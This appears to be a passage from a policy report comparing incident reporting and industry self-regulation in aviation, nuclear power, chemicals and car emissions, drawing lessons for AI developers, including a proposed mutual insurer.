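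Some of the reports described the same problems that investigators later found in the accident. Pilots wrote that controllers had not warned them about helicopters. Controllers described the difficulty of handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time. One tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200 feet. In April 2024 a pilot suggested better separation between airplanes and helicopters after passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without a warning from controllers.

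The NTSB found that the airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union had not recognised an increased risk of collision at the airport. ASIAS had detected some risk near bridges further away, but its data were incomplete. Collision-avoidance equipment does not issue instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground, and about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the milder warnings that it still gives there. The airport's rate of climb or descend instructions was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, so by that measure it appeared safer than average.

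The FAA had radar data without this blind spot but did not routinely combine it to look for patterns. It also had no standard definition of a close encounter, as Jana Price noted in her presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The FAA mostly examined events one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. In 2022 the agency tried a process for identifying the causes of recurring risks, but it paused the process after three months for revision and had not introduced it nationwide by the time of the NTSB's report.

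Fear of punishment, which ASRS was meant to address, also persisted. Price told the board that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. A promise of legal immunity does not protect controllers from retaliation by their managers.

Army pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area, and the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they exceeded altitude limits. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered an alert in an airliner. The FAA required airlines to share information about hazards with outsiders, but its guidance for its own air traffic organisation did not call for this.

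This was partly a failure to share data, but the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives more weight to the failure to act. It includes the FAA's failure to review its data and follow recommendations in the probable cause, and lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known conflict areas, and that the FAA had not acted on them. After the collision, the FAA took about six weeks to remove the relevant section of the route from its charts.

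The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. It has also long wanted more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions and warns pilots about them. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin work on a rule requiring such equipment in busy airspace, but repealed that instruction in 2018. In July 2026 the NTSB was pressing Congress for legislation (AVweb, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Even with compulsory investigations and decades of data, a binding rule can depend on political support that comes only after a disaster.

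### Whether reporting has made flying safer

The best direct evidence that ASRS changes what organisations do comes from its first three months. NASA sent 130 alerts and received 108 responses. In 70 cases, someone had acted or was planning to act on the problem. In 19 of those cases, work had already begun when the alert arrived, so alerts could have prompted action in at most 51 cases, or 47% of those with a response.

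Evidence that the system prevents accidents is much weaker. NASA wrote in 1996 that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt", but in 2026 it acknowledged that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". It credits the system with contributing to better teamwork training for crews, collision-avoidance equipment, and a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. These benefits are plausible, but NASA is assessing its own programme. Other changes happened over the same period, including the introduction of equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain, which the president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls one of the key contributors to the fall in fatal accidents. ASRS also covers the whole country, so researchers cannot compare American pilots who have access to it with similar American pilots who do not.

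The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. The immunity gives pilots who have broken a rule a reason to file, whereas a pilot who notices a badly designed route would file only out of goodwill. Airline and air-taxi pilots wrote 53% of the reports in February 2026 and controllers wrote only 3%, though controllers now also have their own voluntary programme.

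A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. When reports to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part, according to AIN (2025). ASRS is therefore good at revealing that a hazard exists, but cannot reliably measure how common it is or whether it is getting worse. A trigger based on the number of voluntary reports would have the same weakness.

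### What would not carry over to AI

Some of aviation's arrangements would be fairly easy to copy for AI. A government could pay a neutral body to receive reports, remove names and issue alerts, and could give an independent agency the power to investigate serious incidents. Proposals for reporting AI near misses often borrow these features. But other parts of aviation's system depend on conditions that AI development lacks.

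The immunity works because pilots, controllers and mechanics hold licences that they do not want to lose. ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, according to a 2025 NASA statement. An AI engineer has no comparable licence, so a waiver of government penalties would give them little reason to report. They are more likely to worry about losing their job or being sued for revealing confidential information. Protection against these risks would have to bind their employer, as airlines' own programmes do. An AI company deciding whether to report would need a different promise, probably about fines or lawsuits.

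Confidentiality is also easier to maintain in a large industry. If a pilot reports a problem with a common type of airliner, removing the airline's name leaves many possible sources. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a description of a model's tools or test environment may be enough to identify the company. Publishing only averages gives little protection either. If three developers reported an average of 10 incidents each, two that had reported 4 and 6 could compare their numbers and work out that the third had reported 20.

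Airlines also fly similar aircraft to the same airports, so a warning about one runway can help all of them. AI systems differ more, and some details of a failure may be useful only to the company whose system failed. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so warnings about them are more like runway warnings.

The greatest difference between aviation and AI may be that radar tracks aircraft whether or not anyone files a report. Investigators used it to find thousands of encounters near Reagan airport that were missing from the Army's records. The nearest equivalent for AI is the logs that developers keep themselves.

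## Industry bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

Government agencies run aviation's main reporting systems, whereas companies in nuclear power and chemicals set up their own programmes in response to disasters. Both programmes aimed to spread good practice and protect their industry's reputation, but they policed their members very differently.

### A warning that never reached the operators

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, so cooling water kept escaping. One gauge misleadingly showed a high water level, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at about 9% of full power, and its core suffered no damage.

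On 28 March 1979, much the same thing happened at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. This time the reactor was close to full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defended them in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014).

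Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning got lost inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also failed to act on some of what it knew. One of its 1979 memoranda, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, cites newspaper reports that the manufacturer's findings might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious if operators had received them in time.

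United reviewed its crew's 1974 mistake near Dulles and saw no general problem. Someone at Babcock & Wilcox had recognized a general problem, but nobody made sure that the plants heard about it.

### How INPO gets plants to act

In December 1979 the American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

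INPO's exchange of operating experience addresses the failure of 1977 most directly. Plants send INPO accounts of equipment faults, mistakes and near misses. Its staff pick out the events that could happen at other plants, analyse the causes and send all members a warning with recommended actions. INPO's inspectors later check whether each plant has carried out the recommendations.

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years, for about two weeks. The team includes employees of other utilities, who know what good operation looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches people work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, then discusses any weaknesses with the plant's managers. INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

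INPO's president shows the ratings, with company names, to the assembled chief executives of the member companies, but INPO doesn't publish them. Rees considers this peer pressure central to INPO's influence. An executive with a badly rated plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant could ruin. Keeping the ratings from the public probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well INPO does its job.

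A poor rating can also cost a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own liability insurance covers. Utilities therefore have a direct financial interest in one another's safety.

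The NRC backs this system with its power to fine a utility or close its plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They note that INPO has twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The NRC also requires operators to report specified events, so nuclear power, like aviation, has a hybrid regime.

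The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC's regulatory power behind it, because embarrassment in front of other chief executives was not enough by itself. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plans, and the company's top executives left the following year.

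### What the nuclear record can show

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. These shutdowns are a rough measure of safety because each one means something went wrong and the protective systems had to respond.

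Rees credits INPO with a large part in the industry's transformation, but these figures can't separate INPO's effect from the effects of other changes. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Utilities gained experience with plants that had been new in 1980, and some of the worst-performing plants closed. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running.

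There was also no comparison group, because every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on the chemical industry, mention this as a common difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries, because nearly all the companies join at about the same time.

INPO's most embarrassing failure was at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking cooling water had corroded away nearly six inches of the steel reactor vessel, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick. Lochbaum (2017) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

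The NRC missed the corrosion as well. It was concerned about cracks in nozzles on the vessel, but let the plant keep running until 16 February 2002. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reports that the agency said it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. Two federal watchdogs opened investigations into the decision to let the plant keep running, both looking at whether industry pressure had played a part.

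Operators had known since the 1980s that this kind of leak could corrode steel. The corrosion took years to develop, so INPO's inspectors had opportunities to spot the neglect. Unlike in 1977, the plants had the useful knowledge by 2002, but managers had stronger reasons to keep the reactor running than to look for damage.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

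The association had reason to worry about its members' shared reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public did not distinguish between chemical companies, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the view that the programme began as a defensive move to head off "an avalanche of regulation". The threat of regulation was in the background, with no stated condition that would trigger it.

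Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

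### Members compared with non-members

Many chemical companies never joined the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which was impossible for INPO. They also had good data, because since 1987 federal law has required many factories to report their toxic chemical releases, whether or not the company belongs to a voluntary programme.

King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

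The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than similar companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, and the industry improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The firmer finding is that membership brought no visible improvement.

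Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, their slow progress is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Comparing members with non-members can also make the programme look more effective than it is, if the companies that join were already planning to cut pollution.

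The researchers looked for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey would not directly change emissions in Louisiana, so any difference between the Louisiana plant and similar plants outside the programme is more likely to come from membership. This reasoning fails if Dow applies cleaner methods developed in New Jersey to its other plants. The researchers used statistical tests to check for this.

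Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out nearly four years of that decline. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution deserves more confidence than the exact size of the increase. The earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to employment, also found no average reduction, but it found an increase, of 7–9%, in only some versions of the analysis.

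Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation in a way that routine emissions do not, which would have given companies more reason to help one another prevent explosions. If so, an industry body for AI may be better at preventing conspicuous incidents than at getting its members to disclose problems that nobody else would notice.

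The industry changed Responsible Care soon after King and Lenox published their results. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system that replaced the old codes, and to compulsory security measures with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve the programme. The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cannot show whether outside checks solved the problem.

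Without compulsory emissions data, Responsible Care might have kept its good reputation. King and Lenox point out that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Why the two programmes differed

The table compares the programmes as they were before the chemical industry introduced outside verification.

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every utility with a nuclear plant, a few dozen in all | About 180 companies, with many others outside |
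| Who checked performance | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| Consequences of poor performance | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, possible disclosure to the regulator | Gentle pressure and offers of help |
| Regulator's role | The NRC could close a plant | No agency enforced the codes |
| Competition | Limited, as most utilities were regional monopolies | Members competed for customers |

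A shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because both industries had one. King and Lenox suggest that a shared reputation can even misdirect an industry's efforts. Pollution harms a chemical company mainly through public opinion, whereas overfishing directly harms the people who fish. A chemical trade association can therefore help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution.

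The power to impose sanctions is a more convincing explanation. The chemical association had little such power, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. INPO could rely on an insurer and a regulator for penalties that it could not easily impose itself. King and Lenox conclude that an industry programme may need "informed outsiders" who can inspect and penalise individual companies.

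INPO probably also benefited from having few members with similar operations. Utilities ran similar equipment, so a lesson from one plant was often useful at another, and a few dozen chief executives could all know who was falling behind. Chemical companies, by contrast, made products as different as industrial gases and synthetic fibres. But comparing only two industries cannot show how much each difference mattered.

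Frontier AI developers resemble utilities in that there are few of them and they build similar products. Like chemical companies, however, they compete for customers, which makes candour riskier. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when a utility in Georgia learned from its mistakes, but an AI developer might lose a contract if a competitor did the same.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits will not do enough to control the risks, because courts are slow and lack expertise, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in expert investigations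 of what went wrong.

Kvist and Trout have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Trout is a research fellow there, as Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) discloses. But the idea has a long history. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

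A mutual could give a developer a financial reason to warn others about a flaw. Suppose that one of five developers finds and repairs a flaw that the other four still have. Each of the four has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 100, so their expected losses total 40. Warning them would cost the first developer 4 and gain it nothing. If all five shared their losses equally through a mutual, the first developer could expect to pay a fifth of the 40, or 8, so it would be worth spending 4 on a warning to avoid that loss.

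However, each developer would then bear only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, so it would have less reason to prevent them. The mutual would have to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. It would need inspectors like INPO's, with access to logs and test results that developers do not normally show their rivals.

The size of the potential liabilities is a serious obstacle. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026). By comparison, Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share-listing documents that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's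 *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* (2026).

A mutual could draw on its members' own money, but a low limit on its cover would weaken the incentive to share warnings. If the mutual in the example paid only the first 25 of each loss, the first developer's expected share would fall from 8 to 2, and a warning that cost 4 would no longer be worthwhile. Members might also suffer losses at the same time, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

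For this reason, some writers prefer other instruments for the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds would bring in capital from outside the AI industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a developers' mutual as one possibility, alongside catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

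The inspector might also lack independence, since the developers it inspects would own it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to a different scheme, in which developers would choose among state-licensed private auditors. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money by getting it wrong. A mutual meets part of this objection because its members' money is at stake. But members might still agree on lenient standards if they all wanted to release models quickly and thought a disaster unlikely.

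Developers might also refuse to join. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare ways to improve security at AI companies. They expect industry-led certification to give companies only weak incentives to take part, and to set softer requirements so as not to put them off. But they also think companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

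A law could require developers to insure against catastrophic harm but let them set up the mutual themselves. It would probably have to forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns and that covers nobody else, because that developer would not share the cost of its rivals' accidents and so would have no new reason to warn them.

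## Chemical data and car emissions under a stated threat

The chemical industry started Responsible Care under a vague threat of regulation. In two 1998 agreements, by contrast, the authorities said beforehand what would happen if companies fell short. American chemical companies were to publish basic hazard data on their products, and European car makers were to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Both industries fell short, so the authorities had to decide whether to carry out their threats.

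### The High Production Volume Challenge

In April 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a study of 2,863 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least 1 million pounds a year. The agency searched public databases for six basic kinds of data: short-term toxicity, the effects of repeated doses, harm to reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life, and how the chemical behaves in the environment. It found all six kinds for only 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

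That October, EPA announced the High Production Volume Challenge together with the trade associations of the chemical and oil industries and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that had publicised the missing data in 1997. The programme had four steps:

1. A company, or a group of companies, agreed to "sponsor" a chemical. Sign-up closed on 1 December 1999.
2. The sponsor summarised the existing studies and submitted a plan for filling any gaps.
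3. EPA and the public had 120 days to comment on the plan.
4. The sponsor did any tests that were needed and submitted final data by the end of 2004. EPA was to publish everything by the end of 2005.

Companies could also sponsor a chemical through a parallel international programme with the same final deadline.

EPA said from the start that it intended to compel testing of chemicals that nobody sponsored. However, according to its *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), the agency planned to propose testing rules for only "a portion" of the unsponsored chemicals, and had no current plans to include any that companies had sponsored by the deadline. A company could even wait until EPA proposed a rule for its chemical, then volunteer and have the chemical left out of the final rule, provided it kept to the timetable. Companies could therefore escape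 most of the threat by signing up, before they had supplied any data, and they lost little by waiting.

### What the companies delivered

*High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007), written for EDF, is the fullest assessment. The original list had 2,782 chemicals. EPA removed 425, mostly because companies no longer made them in such large amounts, and governments took on another 193 through the international programme. Companies sponsored 1,899 (88%) of the remaining 2,164. The other 265 became known as orphans.

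Companies signed up more readily than they completed the work. By July 2007, two and a half years after the final deadline, sponsors had made initial submissions for 80% of their chemicals and final submissions for only 51%. For 31 chemicals, companies that EPA had publicly praised for volunteering had not even submitted a plan.

"Final" meant only that the sponsor considered the data complete. EPA had barely begun to check the data, and in its first five draft assessments it found gaps in at least two of the final data sets. Sponsors had proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data points. For the rest, they relied on existing studies, many unpublished, or on estimates from similar chemicals. These methods were allowed and spared laboratory animals, but EPA or EDF judged that 83% of the plans they reviewed needed or might need more testing.

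EDF was both a partner in the programme and a campaigner for stricter chemical laws, so it was not neutral when it graded industry a D and EPA a C−. But it had not set out to condemn the programme, which Denison called "incredibly successful" in Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). His later counts also rest largely on official records. EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* gives a higher total, over 2,200 sponsored chemicals, probably because it includes some of the 373 that companies sponsored but that were not on the original list.

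Even half-finished, the Challenge covered more chemicals than compulsory testing had. Denison counts final submissions for 959 chemicals in under nine years, whereas EPA had compelled testing of only about 200 in the previous 30 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the Challenge's advantage, because compulsory tests produced new data, while the Challenge's sponsors mostly compiled existing data or used estimates.

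It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threat. Volunteering cost little because sponsors could group similar chemicals and use old studies, so V in the bargaining formula was small and even a weak threat might have been enough. The companies also had their reputations to consider, because EPA was publishing the names of those that signed up.

A later programme is a rough comparison. By 2002 hundreds more chemicals had reached the 1-million-pound level, and in 2005 the industry announced its own scheme for 574 of them, but companies sponsored only 40%. When companies were deciding whether to join, EPA had spent about five years on its first testing rule without finishing it. That may have made the threat less believable, although the new scheme also had less publicity and no government partner.

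### Why the testing rules took so long

EPA did not need a new law to carry out its threat. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it could already require companies to test a chemical, but only after making three findings:

- The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or companies produce it in substantial quantities and there is, or may be, substantial exposure of people or release into the environment.
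- Existing data are not enough to determine or predict its effects.
- Testing is necessary to obtain the missing data.

EPA needed evidence about a chemical before it could demand evidence about it, which Denison calls a "Catch 22". It could easily establish how much of a chemical was produced, but not people's exposure to it. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, by what route, in what amount and for how long. It had to estimate most of this.

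The EPA then had to propose a rule, answer comments, prepare an economic analysis and get the White House budget office's approval. EPA officials told GAO that a testing rule took 2 to 10 years. The agency had issued such rules for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory.

Industry representatives replied that EPA could first use another power, to demand whatever data companies already held. EPA thought it slow and wasteful to make one rule in order to make another, but eventually did so. Chemical Processing's *Voluntary action might head off additional regulatory measures* reports that a federal advisory committee urged the agency to demand production and exposure data on 276 chemicals. EPA issued rules for 243 in August 2006 and later cut the number to 208. More than six years after sign-up closed, EPA was still collecting the evidence it needed to act on its threat.

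EPA proposed the first testing rule for 37 chemicals in December 2000. The final rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), covered only 17, and EPA soon dropped one of those. EPA proposed the second rule in *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Second Group of Chemicals* (2008). The final version of the second rule appears to be the one for 19 chemicals that The Sustainability Consortium describes.

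| Testing rule | Proposed | Final | Chemicals in final rule | Time from close of sign-up to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2000 | March 2006 | 17 | 6 years 3 months |
| Second | July 2008 | January 2011 | 19 | 11 years 1 month |
| Third | February 2010 | October 2011 | 15 | 11 years 10 months |

Without the chemical that EPA dropped, the three rules covered 50 chemicals, or about 19% of the 265 orphans.

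EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011) explains why the third rule covered fewer chemicals than proposed. EPA had proposed tests for 29 chemicals, then received data indicating that 12 of them no longer had high production, substantial human exposure or substantial release into the environment. Adequate data already existed for one more, and EPA put off a decision on another. Some of these chemicals may never have needed testing, but EPA learned this only by proposing a rule, because it lacked up-to-date information about production and exposure.

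EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2011) covered the last 45 orphans. It proposed compulsory tests for 23 of them, for which, as Denison and Tracy (2012) explain, the agency could show enough exposure. EPA lacked that evidence for the others, so it proposed requiring companies to notify it before putting them to a significant new use. If exposure to a chemical was low, EPA would at least hear before a new use raised it. The plan was still only a proposal in April 2012, when EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2012) announced a public meeting about it.

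None of these rules dealt with sponsors that had signed up but not delivered their data. In January 2012, seven years after the deadline for final data, the Environmental Defense Fund was asking EPA for a testing rule to cover sponsored chemicals that still lacked basic data.

Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA has been able to require tests by issuing an order, without a full rulemaking. However, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has issued no test order since October 2024. The firm thinks EPA is unlikely to issue orders for five chemicals it made a high priority in December 2024 until companies hand over their existing studies. Companies now have until 2027 to do so.

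### The car makers' agreement

The European agreement was about emissions, so it is evidence about how triggers work, not about whether companies share information. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter below the 1995 average of 186 grams for all new cars in the EU. Japanese and Korean car makers promised to reach the same average by 2009.

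In its formal recommendation of February 1999, the Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. There was an interim check in 2003, when the average was supposed to be between 165 and 170 grams.

ACEA passed the check easily, with an average of about 163 grams, but the range was too lenient to give much warning, because car makers could pass while well behind schedule. Steady progress from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average down to about 158 by 2003 (186 − 46 × 8/13).

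By 2004 the average for all new cars, including Japanese and Korean ones, was 163 grams. The industry had cut 23 grams in nine years and had four years left to cut another 23. In August 2006 the Commission told car makers to step up their efforts and warned them again that it might legislate. In February 2007 it announced that it would propose a binding law because it had concluded that the EU would otherwise miss its longer-term goal of 120 grams.

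The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, 14 above the target. This figure covers all car makers and the countries that had since joined the EU, so ACEA's own result was slightly different. Car makers blamed customers' taste for bigger, more powerful cars and safety rules that added weight. High fuel taxes and the spread of diesel engines were also reducing emissions, so the agreement was not responsible for all of the progress car makers had made.

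The EU adopted Regulation 443/2009 on 23 April 2009. Its main terms were:

- New cars had to average 130 grams. The requirement applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and rose in stages to all of them in 2015.
- Each manufacturer had its own target, which depended on the weight of its cars. One whose cars were 200 kg heavier than the reference weight was allowed about 139 grams.
- Until 2018, a manufacturer over its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. Being 5 grams over would cost €235 per car, or €235 million for a company selling a million cars.
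- The average was to fall to 95 grams from 2020.

The regulation made a major change by setting a target for each manufacturer. ACEA had promised a single average for its members, so a company that did nothing could hope that others would make up the difference, as in Dawson and Segerson's example with two polluters. Under the regulation, each manufacturer paid for its own excess emissions, though several could choose to combine their averages.

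The missed target was probably only one cause of the law. In March 2007 EU leaders agreed to cut total greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, which would have put pressure on car makers in any case.

### Scoring the two triggers

The table scores each agreement against the six elements of a trigger. The scores are a matter of judgement.

| Element | Chemical data | Car emissions |
|---|---|---|
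| Indicator | Partly. EPA could count sponsors easily, but not complete data sets. | Yes. Average emissions of new cars. |
| Threshold | Partly. Any unsponsored chemical could face a rule, but EPA planned rules for only some. | Yes. 140 grams in 2008, with a range of 165–170 in 2003. |
| Who observes | Partly. EPA, relying heavily on what companies submitted. | Yes. National governments, using official tests and registrations. |
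| Review date | Yes. December 1999 for sponsors and the end of 2004 for data. | Yes. 2003 and 2008. |
| Consequence prepared in advance | Partly. EPA had the legal power but not the findings. | No. The Commission had promised a proposal, without drafting one. |
| Who decides | Yes. EPA, subject to White House review. | Partly. The Commission could propose a law, but the European Parliament and national governments had to pass it. |

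The car agreement better specified the condition that would trigger regulation, but EPA was better prepared, at least on paper, to carry out its threat under the chemical programme. It could act under an existing law without asking Congress. The Commission needed a new law and the support of governments with large car industries to protect, yet it still finished sooner.

### How long the threats took to carry out

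When sign-up closed in December 1999, EPA could see which chemicals had no sponsor. It issued the first testing rule 6 years and 3 months later. The results of the tests it required were due in May 2007, 7 years and 5 months after the sign-up deadline. Most of the unsponsored chemicals came under a later testing rule or none at all.

For cars, a reasonable starting point is February 2007, when the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach was not enough. The law followed 2 years and 2 months later. The first binding targets took effect in January 2012, 4 years and 11 months from that starting point, and applied to every new car in January 2015, after 7 years and 11 months. Each delay is about six months longer if counted from August 2006, when the figures showed how far behind the industry was.

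If the Commission had required an earlier interim target of 158 grams in 2003, it would have known by about 2005 that the industry was behind, and might have had a law in place by the 2008 deadline.

Some of the car delay was unavoidable, because manufacturers need several years to redesign a car. Companies need much less time to report what they already know, so a duty to share information could take effect soon after it becomes law. The chemical rules were slow because the agency had to prove its case for each chemical and lacked the evidence to do so, a problem more relevant to information sharing than the time needed to redesign a car.

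### What outside measurement settled

Every new car model needs an official emissions test before it can go on sale, and buyers have to register their cars. Governments could therefore calculate the average emissions of new cars without asking the car makers. The companies could hardly claim an average of 140 grams when it was still 154, though they could argue about the reasons.

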